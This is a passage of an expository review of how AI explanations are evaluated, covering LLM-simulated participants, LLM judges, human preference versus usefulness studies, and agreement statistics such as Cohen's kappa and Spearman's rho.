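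Chen and colleagues also tested whether a language model could replace the people who made the predictions in that experiment. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa averaged 0.504 between two people, compared with 0.486 between GPT-4 and people and 0.339 between the older GPT-3 and people. On a harder task, predicting which of two replies a model would prefer, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more than they agreed with one another (0.296 against 0.265), but agreement between people was itself low.

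Their best argument for using a task is that opinions were almost useless as a substitute. People rated how plausible the explanations were, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.012 with precision. Noise cannot fully explain this, because different people's ratings had a correlation of 0.388 with each other. An evaluator who had only asked which explanations were convincing would have learned almost nothing about which ones helped people predict the model.

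*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a complete user study with language models as the participants. In the original study, by Celar and Byrne, an app predicted whether drinkers were over the legal limit for driving, or whether unfamiliar chemicals were safe. Participants rated the helpfulness of 16 explanations, predicted the app's output for 16 new cases and said how confident they were. Some read explanations of what caused an output, and others read counterfactual explanations of what would have changed it. The best two of seven models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o Mini, reproduced six of the study's nine statistical results.

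All seven models did best on the prediction task and worst on confidence. We would expect this if language models are better at doing a participant's task than at reporting a participant's feelings, but one study is weak evidence. Models tended to match the human results better when they had access to their earlier answers, as human participants do through memory. Averaging each model's answers over repeated runs improved the match in 11 of 14 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other three.

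### Five human studies and 14 models

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, report a much broader test. They argue that an explanation's value depends on its purpose, and they define that value as the average result people achieve after using the explanation, such as a quiz score for a teaching explanation. For each of five purposes, they adapted one published human study and ran it with 14 language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.8 Opus and several open-weight models.

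| Purpose | What people did in the original study | Measure | Main changes for the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Learned about blood alcohol from examples with counterfactual, causal or no explanations | Accuracy on new cases | Invented data with unnamed features, because the models may know the real formula |
| Reliance | Predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, alone or with AI advice that came with feature scores or similar cases | Accuracy | Reconstructed cases, because the originals were not available |
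| Engagement | Read different explanations for a film recommendation | Stated likelihood of seeing the film, from 1 to 7 | Six of the 21 explanations, with a placeholder for the title |
| Model improvement | Edited a diabetes model's training data, with information about the data, the model or both | Accuracy after retraining | Prompts with text and a picture in place of an interactive tool, and five attempts |
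| Recourse | Imagined that a bank had refused them a loan, and read plans for getting it accepted | Willingness to carry out the plan, from 1 to 7 | 200 new plans based on German loan data |

For the first four studies, the researchers ranked the explanations by the model's average results and compared this ranking with the human one. They used rankings because earlier research had found that language models often match humans on which condition does better in an experiment, but not on the averages themselves.

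| Study | What the model had to rank | Average rank correlation | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 3 explanations | 0.71 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
| Reliance | 3 conditions | 0.67 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| Engagement | 6 explanations | 0.76 | 0.41 to 0.90 |
| Model improvement | 3 explanations | 0.57 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
| Recourse | 200 plans | 0.51 | 0.15 to 0.76 |

With three conditions and no ties, the correlation can take only four values. It is 1 if the ranking matches the human order, 0.5 if one neighbouring pair is swapped, −0.5 if two of the three pairs are reversed, and −1 if the whole order is reversed. Eight of the 14 models reproduced the human order for teaching, six for model improvement and four for reliance, though a random ranking would also match it one time in six.

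Three scores were negative. Gemma 3 27B scored −0.5 on teaching, and Claude 4.8 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored −0.5 on model improvement. The two Claude models had reproduced the human order perfectly for teaching and reliance, so a model that does well on one task may do poorly on another. These estimates are also uncertain. When Kenny and colleagues resampled the models' responses, the 95% intervals for the two negative Claude scores ran from −1 to about 0.5. Qwen3.5 122B had a perfect score on model improvement, but its interval ran from −1 to 1.

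Model improvement was a difficult test, partly because the original study, with 70 healthcare professionals, had found only small differences between some of the explanations. The language models also misread their inputs. A language model reviewed 420 of their proposals and found that 21% contradicted the numbers, rules or settings in the prompt. The accuracy scores were also coarse. Of the 40 proposals that beat a model's previous best, 19 did so by classifying just one more of 116 patients correctly.

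The original recourse study found that people were moderately less willing to carry out plans that required larger changes. Kenny and colleagues tested 14 language models for the same tendency, and all of them had it. The test used new plans that no person had rated, so the recourse figure does not measure agreement with people's ratings. And because the human tendency was only moderate, a model with a correlation of 0.76 is not necessarily more like people than one with 0.50.

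In both the recourse and engagement studies, the language model also gave a rating instead of performing a task with a correct answer, which makes it more like a judge than a participant in a prediction task. Ratings can depend on personal taste, which may be hard to simulate. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) found that GPT-4o did not accurately reproduce the behaviour of 30 people in an experiment on writing preferences. They attribute this to signs of bias and a lack of depth in its writing and judgement, but present the study as an illustration of design problems, not as a verdict on simulated participants.

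The averages may also be somewhat too favorable, because Kenny and colleagues left two analyses out of the main results after finding problems with them. One was a second reliance task, in which the models identified people's professions from their biographies. The models were so accurate without help that explanations could do little to improve their answers. The other analysis counted how many features a recourse plan changed, which treats reducing a loan by one Deutsche Mark the same as reducing it by a thousand. Both decisions are reasonable, and the appendices include the results, but a team running a new simulation will not know in advance which tasks are unsuitable.

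The models could also have benefited from knowing the published studies. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to recall the film study's ratings, its answers correlated with the real ones at only 0.208, so it probably did not succeed by remembering them. The researchers checked only one model and one way of asking.

Kenny and colleagues suggest simulating a study first to find promising explanations, which researchers then test on people. They also warn that treating agreement between models as evidence about people could favour explanations that work for models but fail the people affected.

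### When a simulator preserves the human order

A simulated participant can get every score wrong and still rank the explanations correctly. Kenny and colleagues compare this to two badly calibrated thermometers. If both read about five degrees too high, they still show which of two rooms is warmer.

Let H(a) be people's average result with explanation a, and M(a) the simulator's. The simulator's error, e(a), is the difference between them:

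M(a) = H(a) + e(a)

Subtracting the same equation for explanation b gives:

M(a) − M(b) = [H(a) − H(b)] + [e(a) − e(b)]

Suppose people do better with a, so that H(a) − H(b) is positive. The simulator will also do better with a as long as the second bracket does not cancel the first. This is certain whenever

|e(a) − e(b)| < H(a) − H(b)

The difference between the simulator's two errors must be smaller than the human gap. Even large errors don't matter if they are similar, because the part they share cancels.

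In the teaching study, people averaged 63.6% with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% with none. They scored 2.2 points higher with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones, 2.4 points higher with causal explanations than with none, and 4.6 points higher with counterfactual explanations than with none. The table shows three hypothetical simulators, with their errors in brackets.

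| Explanation | People | Simulator A | Simulator B | Simulator C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6 | 80.0 (+16.4) | 80.0 (+16.4) | 85.0 (+21.4) |
| Causal | 61.4 | 78.5 (+17.1) | 81.0 (+19.6) | 78.0 (+16.6) |
| None | 59.0 | 75.0 (+16.0) | 75.0 (+16.0) | 75.0 (+16.0) |

Simulator A's scores are all at least 16 points too high, but its errors for counterfactual and causal explanations differ by only 0.7 points, less than the human gap of 2.2. The difference in errors is also smaller than the human gap for the other two pairs, so A gets the whole order right. Simulator B's errors for counterfactual and causal explanations differ by 3.2 points in favour of the causal ones, which is more than the human gap, so B wrongly ranks causal explanations first.

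Simulator C shows why the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Its errors for counterfactual and causal explanations differ by 4.8 points, more than twice the human gap of 2.2 points, so it fails the condition. It still ranks the two types correctly, because the difference in errors favours the type that people also did better with and so widens the gap to 7 points. The order is reversed only when the difference in errors favours the worse type and is larger than the human gap.

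Even an unbiased simulator could get the order of two conditions wrong by chance when they are only 2.2 points apart. Each language model answered 300 questions per condition, and at an accuracy of around 62%, the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 300), or about 2.8 points. Asking the same questions in every condition probably makes the comparisons more precise than this figure suggests, but not enough to rule out such an error.

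Larger samples reduce the random part of the error. With 100 responses per explanation, the models' rankings agreed with their own full results on an average of 93.4% of comparisons, and with 300 responses, on 96.7%. But larger samples do not correct a consistent bias, so a simulator whose bias produces a wrong ranking will produce it more reliably.

Researchers also can't check whether the condition holds for a new explanation without knowing how people would do, which is what the simulation was meant to predict. They can at least guess whether the human gap will be large. Across 26 pairs of conditions from four of the studies, more models reproduced the human order when the human gap was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.54. This suggests using simulated participants to compare very different conditions, such as a narrative and no explanation, rather than two similar prompts. But small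 human studies can also detect large differences, so simulation is least reliable for the comparisons where it would save the most money.

### Solving the task without the explanation

A simulated participant may get the right answer without using the explanation. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested explanations of three small language models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini was the simulated participant and predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. The table gives the lowest and highest gain across the three models, in percentage points.

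| Explanation of the first answer | Gain |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| A fixed template that quotes the most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| A reason the model gave after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| A fluent sentence that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the attributions | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| A fixed template that quotes the most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The fluent sentence, which is the closest to a narrative, was much less useful than a plain template with a quotation. But the largest gain is partly misleading, because about three quarters of it was not specific to the model that produced the reasoning. Hong and Roth also used one model's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers. Llama's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24.0 points when it was predicting Llama's answers, and by an average of 18.2 points when it was predicting the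 other two models' answers. If the reasoning includes the fact that the passage never mentions a certain office, for example, it helps predict any competent model's answer to a question about that office.

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models as simulated participants to evaluate *concept-based explanations*, which describe a text classifier through the groups of words that its internal features respond to. The simulator receives a description of the task, then example texts with the classifier's predictions, and finally predicts the classifier's output for new texts. Explanations may appear in the first two stages but not in the last, where they could give away the answer. GPT-4o-mini completed 24,560 experimental settings for about $7, and three simulators ranked the explanation methods similarly.

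When GPT-4o-mini could see the real names of the classes, such as "surgeon", explanations made no detectable difference. Poché and colleagues suspected that the model was classifying the texts itself and ignoring the explanations. When they replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0", explanations produced a clear gain. The researchers acknowledged having no proof that people would rank the explanation methods the same way.

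In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues repeated the work with four newer simulators and six datasets, and added attributions and written rationales to the explanations. For each test, they chose texts so that the classifier labelled exactly half of them correctly. A simulator that ignored the classifier and labelled every text correctly would therefore score 50%.

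One control prompt contained only the task and the class names, with no examples, predictions or explanations. Simulators still scored above 70% with it on several datasets. To reach 70%, a simulator must reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The prompt gave no information about the classifier, so the same texts were probably hard for both.

Adding information to the prompt changed little. Simulators gave the same answer under two different prompts 77% to 90% of the time, depending on the pair. For three of the four simulators, concept explanations typically raised accuracy by only one to three points, and written rationales did not reliably help any of them. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with explanations.

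Film reviews gave the clearest evidence that the simulators were classifying the text themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output. Given only the class names, every simulator correctly labeled more than 90% of the reviews as positive or negative. But they matched the classifier only about half the time, because the classifier mislabeled about half the reviews.

Very different explanations could receive the same score. For a classifier that had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart, one method described the "dentist" class with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry". Another listed only words that counted against the class, such as "Professor" and "Faculty". Both methods averaged 71.2% on this group of professions. Telling the simulators to reproduce the classifier's output even when their own answers would differ generally lowered their scores.

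Poché and colleagues leave open the possibility that simulators sometimes use explanations. The gains from explanations were clearest for groups of emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where general knowledge helps less. Their study covered only simulators with up to 15 billion parameters, without step-by-step reasoning, so more capable models may behave differently. However, Kenny and colleagues ran into a similar problem with larger models on the biography task that they left out of their main results.

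People also bring prior knowledge to a study, but if they resemble the intended readers, the study should take that knowledge into account. A language model may contain far more knowledge than those readers have, so an explanation that adds nothing for the model could still help the readers.

### Explanations that give away the label

Poché and colleagues showed that hiding the class names, which was meant to force simulators to use the explanations, creates another shortcut. They invented an explanation that contains only the name of the class. If the prompt calls surgeons "Class_0", this explanation associates Class_0 with the concept "surgeon". The simulator can then translate the label and classify the biographies as before, without learning anything about how the classifier works.

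This empty explanation's average score was 2.2 percentage points higher than the best real method's and 13.8 points higher than the score with no explanation. Its advantage came from revealing the hidden class names, since its score differed from the score with no explanation by only 0.2 points when the prompt showed the real names.

Removing the class names from the explanations would not solve the problem, because other words reveal them too. An explanation that associates Class_0 with "teeth" and "Dentistry" identifies the class almost as clearly as the word "dentist" would. Part of the real methods' scores may therefore come from revealing the class, and it is impossible to tell from the scores how large that part is.

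Researchers had already tried to correct for a related kind of leakage, in which an explanation gives away the very answer that the simulator must predict. *Leakage-adjusted simulatability*, introduced in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), has three steps:

1. Give the simulator only the explanation. If it can predict the output, the explanation leaks.
2. Calculate the average gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations.
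3. Take the plain average of the two gains, however many explanations are in each group.

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and produce an average gain of 40 points, while the other 20 produce an average gain of 5. The ordinary average is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 5 = 33 points, but the adjusted score weights the two groups equally, which gives (40 + 5) / 2 = 22.5. The adjustment reduces the reward for leaking without removing it. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) notes that the adjustment can fail when leakage is very common. If 98 of the 100 explanations leaked, half of the score would depend on the remaining two.

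Poché and colleagues recommend several controls for future simulations:

- Include many cases that the explained model gets wrong, because a simulator that merely solves the task will do badly on them.
- Include an explanation that only leaks the label, to check whether the ranking rewards leakage.
- Use several simulators, prefer the more capable ones, and report the results for each.
- Repeat the test with enough different samples, and report the size of each gain as well as its statistical significance.
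- Choose new or difficult tasks that a simulator cannot easily solve from its training.

Models that contradict common sense would make especially good tests of narratives about tabular data. In the forest trained on old German loan applications, a lack of savings counted in the applicant's favour. A simulated participant relying on general knowledge would predict the opposite. If it correctly predicted the forest's decisions on applicants without savings only after reading the narrative, the narrative was probably the reason.

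## Do people prefer the explanations that help them?

A simulated participant has to get something right, whereas a preference study or an LLM judge produces only opinions. This difference matters if opinions are a poor guide to which explanations help. Critics of preference studies argue as follows:

1. An explanation should help its reader do something, such as predict the model or notice its mistakes.
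2. People do not reliably prefer the explanation that helps them more.
3. A proxy that agrees with people's preferences picks the explanations they would pick.
4. So even a proxy that agrees with people perfectly will not reliably pick the more helpful explanation.

The conclusion about proxies can be put in numbers. Suppose people prefer the more helpful of two explanations in a share h of pairs, and a proxy makes the same choice as people in a share a of pairs. If the proxy's disagreements with people have nothing to do with helpfulness, it picks the more helpful explanation in this share of pairs:

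ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)

When h is 60%, raising the proxy's agreement with people from 80% to 100% increases its share of correct choices only from 56% to 60%. When h is 40%, the same change lowers that share from 44% to 40%. A proxy can choose better than people only by disagreeing with them when they choose wrongly. A program that compares narratives with the SHAP table does this when it rejects a false narrative that readers like, but a validation study based on preferences would count the rejection as an error.

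*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the same concern about training. Explanations optimised for human preference may not lead to good decisions, so the paper proposes optimising them for good decisions instead.

All this depends on whether the explanations people prefer differ from the ones that help them. To find out, researchers have to collect participants' opinions and measure their performance in the same study.

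### Liking an explanation and catching the AI's mistakes

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had people decide whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on a plate of food. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each of 24 plates and was wrong about a quarter of them. For half of the plates, 65 participants saw a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised, and for the other half they saw four plates that the AI had classed as similar.

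| | Ingredient list | Similar plates |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall | 63% | 37% |
| Chosen as more helpful | 68% | 32% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

Most people preferred the ingredient lists but caught more of the AI's mistakes with the similar plates. The lists were not clearly worse overall, because the AI was usually right, and the 3-point difference in those cases was in the lists' favour. If we take both differences at face value, the lists would lead to better decisions whenever the AI was wrong less than about one time in six. But the 3-point difference was not statistically significant, while the 15-point difference in catching mistakes was. Catching mistakes is also the main reason to have a person check an AI's recommendations, so most people preferred the explanation that was less useful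 for that purpose.

People's preferences also changed with the task. In a separate experiment, Buçinca and colleagues asked 183 people to predict the AI's answer rather than make their own decision. This time 62% preferred the similar plates, and 61% said the ingredient lists required more thought. The researchers suspect that people who have to study an explanation prefer the easier one, while people making a decision can skip the hard one and trust the AI. Participants in a preference study who are told to read two narratives closely could therefore prefer a different one from the one users would prefer at work.

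The prediction task did not show which kind of explanation was more helpful either, since accuracy was 64% with both. This is a problem for simulated participants as well as for preference studies, because a simulator that exactly reproduced people's results on this task would have shown no difference between the two kinds, even though they led to very different results when people made their own decisions.

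*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found a similar problem with explanations written by language models. When asked which explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, people gave the highest ratings to explanations generated independently of the AI's reasoning. They gave the lowest ratings to its reasoning traces, which they called helpful in 56.5% of cases. People became worse at detecting wrong answers as the explanations became more convincing. For some types of explanation, though, most of the answers whose explanations people rated unhelpful were wrong, so people who trusted those answers less were right to do so.

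### Ratings and the ability to predict a model

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether the explanations people rate highly help them predict a model. They trained 32 students, all of whom had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 predictions about two models. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether someone earned over $50,000. The students predicted each model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. Both models were wrong in half of the cases, so the students could not succeed by working out the true answer. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The results for the income model were:

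| Explanation | Average rating | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 5.36 | +11.3 |
| Composite (all of the others combined) | 5.10 | +0.3 |
| Anchor (rules under which the prediction rarely changes) | 4.99 | +5.0 |
| Decision boundary (edits that reverse the prediction) | 4.61 | +5.3 |
| Prototype (a similar known case) | 4.20 | +1.7 |

LIME had the highest rating and the only statistically significant gain, so a team that relied on ratings would have chosen well. But the composite had the second-highest rating and almost no effect. Students may have liked the extra information without being able to use it.

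Individual ratings also did not reliably predict which explanations helped. For the income model, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.6 and +5.3 points in the chance of a correct prediction, and the range for film reviews was almost the same. Hase and Bansal point out that this does not prove there is no association. If each step on the scale added 5 points, the highest and lowest ratings would be about 30 points apart, and ratings would be quite informative.

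A more recent experiment suggests that explanations can raise people's confidence far more than their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. When they saw its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. A survey that measured only confidence would have made the explanations look much more helpful than they were.

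### When a rationale helps someone answer a question

Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, measured a different kind of usefulness. People answered a general-knowledge or science question, read a language model's rationale for its own answer, then answered again. The researchers called a rationale useful if it turned a wrong answer into a right one, and not useful if people were wrong after reading it. If people were right both times, its effect was unclear.

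| Result | StrategyQA questions | OBQA questions |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 17.8% | 15.3% |
| Not useful | 35.0% | 54.9% |
| Unclear | 47.2% | 29.9% |

The usefulness figures are low partly because the definition is strict, since a rationale cannot correct someone who is already right. Rationales corrected at least a third of the answers that people first got wrong on StrategyQA (17.8 out of at most 52.8). The three models are also old (the best is a version of GPT-3), so current models would probably do better.

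Joshi and colleagues examined measures that might replace this test. They asked people to judge the rationales on eight properties, including grammar, factual validity and whether they added new information. No single property or pair was enough to identify the useful rationales, although a combination of six was associated with usefulness. The automatic measures did worse. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), usefulness had an association of 0.035 with whether the model's own answer was correct and 0.041 with similarity to a human-written rationale.

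The researchers then built a simple simulated participant, which checks whether a rationale helps another language model answer related questions. The association between its scores and usefulness was 0.227, better but still weak. Training a model to score well on this measure raised its share of useful rationales from 15.1% to 17.0% and reduced the share that left people with the wrong answer from 44.1% to 40.2%.

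One example shows why explanations can't be judged by task score alone. People were asked whether the gangster Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, a movement of the 1920s. The rationale wrongly put the movement's start in the late 1600s and Capone's birth in 1888 instead of 1899. These dates still implied that Capone lived after the movement began, so they led people to the right answer. The rationale therefore counted as useful, though anyone who checked its facts would have rejected it.

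### Explanations that contain no information

A *placebic* explanation looks like an explanation but tells the reader nothing new. The term comes from a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people would accept an uninformative excuse for a small inconvenience. Placebic explanations are a good test of ratings because any sound measure of quality should score them low.

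Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to choose the best age for someone to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the right answer after each one. One group received no explanations. Another received placebic ones, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run", which only repeated the answer. The third group received actionable explanations, for example that someone who will live a long time should claim later to get higher monthly payments. All three groups then did ten more cases without explanations.

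On the test, people who had read actionable explanations were off by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years for those who had read placebic explanations, which only restated the answer, and 2.87 years for those who had read none. The placebic group did significantly worse than the actionable group but was equally satisfied with the AI agent, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference in accuracy.

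Other questions in the survey may have been more sensitive. The actionable explanations scored somewhat higher for explanatory power. The difference was not significant, but with 63 people per group, a real difference of that size would usually go undetected. People who made smaller errors also gave higher ratings for explanatory power (a correlation of −0.32 between rating and error) and for the practice section (−0.39). But they gave these ratings after the test had shown them their errors, so doing well may have caused the higher ratings. These correlations may also reflect differences between people unrelated to what they read, so they do not help a researcher choose between explanations.

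An earlier experiment by Shymanski and colleagues used chess puzzles. For one move, the placebic explanation was that it was "the most advantageous", while the actionable one was that the pawn attacked the king and rook at once. Actionable explanations again led to better test scores than placebic ones, but satisfaction did not differ significantly. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers discarded 163 of 371 test attempts as incomplete, too slow or full of mistakes.

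Neither experiment found that people were more satisfied when they were given explanations. This counts against the researchers' claim that almost any explanation raises satisfaction. In the chess study, the screen blurred whenever an explanation appeared, which may have annoyed people enough to hide an effect.

### Whose preference should count

Readers with different knowledge may disagree about the same explanation. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues showed 9 AI experts and 11 laypeople conversations about predictions of credit approval and diabetes risk. Each of the 20 conversations came with two possible replies, one from a fixed template and one from a language model. Participants rated both replies from 1 to 5.

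| Rating | Experts: template | Experts: language model | Laypeople: template | Laypeople: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Factual correctness, SHAP replies only | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |

Experts found the language model's replies less accurate than the templates. Laypeople found them slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups generally preferred the language model's replies, and laypeople did so even for the SHAP explanations, where the model made the most mistakes. The researchers had reversed the direction of some SHAP charts to make them easier to read, and the model sometimes read them the usual way despite its instructions.

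The accuracy ratings should be treated with caution because individual raters hardly agreed about factual correctness. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.018 among experts and 0.036 among laypeople, even though Feustel and colleagues calculated it from the three most consistent raters in each group. Some of the templates were also technical and badly worded, which probably made the language model's replies look better. The usefulness scores are opinions, since nobody had to use the explanations for anything.

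Neither group's preference should decide whether a reply is factually correct, because a program or a careful reader can check it against the SHAP values. Laypeople's opinions matter more for clarity, since they have to understand the reply. The choice of raters also affects any proxy built on their ratings. For example, a judge trained only on these laypeople's preferences would learn to favour fluent replies that reverse the signs of the SHAP values, and its developers would see its high agreement with the laypeople as a success.

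### When LLM judges prefer explanations that do not teach

The explanations that LLM judges rate highest are not always the ones that help people most. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025, *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*) tried to teach people to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best strategy is to choose a test that splits the suspect parts evenly, so that eight suspects become four whatever the result. A program learned this strategy, several language models turned it into prose, and three LLM judges scored the explanations.

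The judges preferred these explanations to ones that a single language model wrote directly. In two other domains, a game and a sorting method, they also preferred generated explanations to hand-written templates, although the templates had taught people in earlier research. The judges' criteria included depth, creativity and level of detail, which put short templates at a disadvantage.

The researchers then tested explanations of the circuit strategy on 144 people. Of these, 40 learned from practice alone, 62 also read the generated explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts. Everyone then chose tests for circuits, water pipes and a number-search puzzle. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of these tasks, so the high scores from the judges did not correspond to better learning.

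This does not show that people learned more from explanations the judges disliked, because the judges compared generated explanations with templates in domains the human trial did not cover. The expert-written explanations had no significant overall benefit either. They helped the 56 people who had done well on their first attempt, but Ai and colleagues describe this subgroup analysis as exploratory. They suggest that the generated texts were too long and complex for the task, which the judges' criteria did not penalise. High-scoring explanations could also contain errors. When experts reviewed the top quarter, they rejected some for ignoring the structure of the circuit.

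Human preferences can depend on superficial features too. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025), people answered maths and trivia questions using step-by-step plans written by language models. Neither people's nor language models' preferences predicted which plans helped. Features such as brevity and overlap with the words of the question often predicted which plan was preferred, but not which one helped. Plans are instructions, not explanations of predictions, but a team that chooses between two narratives by preference also risks picking the less helpful one.

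### Narratives that reassure without informing

Lukassen and colleagues ran the most direct test of SHAP narratives. They used forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use and collected 2,730 answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the narratives. In each row below, the comparison condition included the same data without a narrative. An odds ratio above 1 means that the narratives improved the odds of a correct answer.

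| Task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% | 0.83 (0.47 to 1.48) |
| The same task, in a test that included narratives about the wrong week | 45.0% | 47.9% | 1.24 (0.68 to 2.28) |
| Predict how the forecast changes when its inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% | 1.37 (0.79 to 2.37) |
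| Estimate a new forecast's error after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% | 1.86 (0.75 to 4.61) |

The researchers detected no improvement in accuracy, but the intervals are too wide to rule one out. In the third row, for instance, an odds ratio of 2.37 would raise a 53% chance of being right to 73%. Three of the four estimates favour the narratives, so a larger study might find a modest benefit.

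The study used narratives about the wrong week as a placebo. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without a narrative, 3.90 with one about the wrong week and 3.95 with the right one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that confidence depends more on the presence of text than on its content. This is plausible, but the increase with wrong-week narratives just missed statistical significance. In the first task, adding a narrative to the full data did not significantly raise confidence either.

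The fifth task had the clearest result. The researchers altered the data on past electricity use so that it no longer fitted the season, which made the forecasts unreliable. The language models detected 30% of these forecasts without narratives, but only 15% with them. The narratives described the distorted SHAP values as if they made sense.

However, the narratives also reduced false alarms, from 5.0% of normal forecasts to 1.7%. The narratives may therefore have made the models more likely to call any forecast reliable, without making them much worse at telling good forecasts from bad ones. The missed forecasts are still a serious problem for a user who relies on warnings, but a lower threshold for raising an alarm might fix it.

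The readers in all five tasks were language models, as were the judges that had rated such narratives highly, so this study compares one proxy for people with another. Simulated participants can also take shortcuts, such as solving a task from general knowledge, so a person who needs the narrative might gain more from it. But fluent text may also reassure people more easily than it reassures language models. In the 28-person study of GPT-4's explanations, confidence also rose with little gain in accuracy, which makes the result more credible, but nobody has yet repeated these five tasks with people.

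### Where preference and performance agree

People sometimes prefer the explanations that help them. Buçinca and colleagues found that giving people explanations, rather than only the AI's recommendations, raised the average helpfulness rating from 3.26 to 3.78 out of 5 and the share of correct decisions from 68% to 74%. LIME was the highest-rated explanation of the income model and also helped people most. In the "Tell Me a Story!" comprehension survey, people did better on some questions with the narratives, and most found the narratives faster to use.

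*Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) reports that people gave higher ratings to language models' step-by-step reasoning when it also worked for other models, especially if it led those models to consistent answers. But the comparison covered only four combinations of models, and it measured how the reasoning affected models, not people.

These results fit a weaker version of the critics' claim, that preference is an unreliable guide to usefulness, particularly when all the options are fluent and look informative. They count against the stronger view that preferences are useless. Even the weaker claim would make a proxy's agreement with preferences poor evidence that the proxy measures usefulness.

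### Explanations that nobody reads

Defenders of preference studies can reply that an explanation has to be read before it can help. Participants in an experiment read what the researcher gives them, but a busy loan officer can ignore a dull narrative. Buçinca and colleagues accept that preference and trust may predict whether people will pay attention to explanations in real use. If r is the share of users who read an explanation and g is the average gain for those who do, then

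average benefit = r × g

A dry explanation that improves decisions by 6 percentage points, but that only 30% of users read, has an average benefit of 1.8 points. A livelier one that improves decisions by 3 points, and that 80% of users read, has an average benefit of 2.4 points. A task study that made everyone read both would rank the dry one higher, even though the livelier one helps users more on average.

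Making an explanation more popular doesn't make it useful if the explanation has no effect on decisions, and does more harm if the explanation makes people miss the AI's mistakes. Stated preferences also only roughly predict what people will read. Instead of asking loan officers which explanations they prefer, a bank could record how many open each one and check whether those who do make better decisions.

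Some explanations also have purposes that an accuracy score does not measure. An explanation of a film recommendation succeeds if it interests the viewer, so a rating of interest measures its success almost directly. A rejected loan applicant may want a respectful, easy-to-follow explanation even if they have no further decision to make. In such cases, it makes sense to validate a proxy against the opinions of the people who will receive the explanation, as long as a separate check confirms that the explanation is true.

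## How to tell whether a proxy agrees with people

A team that has chosen its readers' opinions as the standard for its explanations still has to find out whether its proxy reproduces those opinions. "Validated against humans" can describe very different results. One team may mean that its LLM judge made the same choice as one annotator on 64 of 100 pairs, and another that its judge's average grades rose and fell roughly in line with those of 48 participants. These results support different decisions, and either kind can look impressive even when the judge is useless.

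### Three statistics that can disagree

*Percentage agreement* is the share of items to which the proxy and a person give the same rating. *Cohen's kappa* adjusts this for luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement we would expect if both raters handed out their usual mix of ratings at random. *Rank correlation* ignores the ratings themselves and compares the order in which they put the items. Spearman's version, when there are no ties, is

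ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items.

Suppose a reader grades ten football narratives from 1 to 5. Eight are good, one contains a wrong number, and one reverses the effect of the shots. Judge A gives every narrative a 4, while judge B always grades one point lower than the reader.

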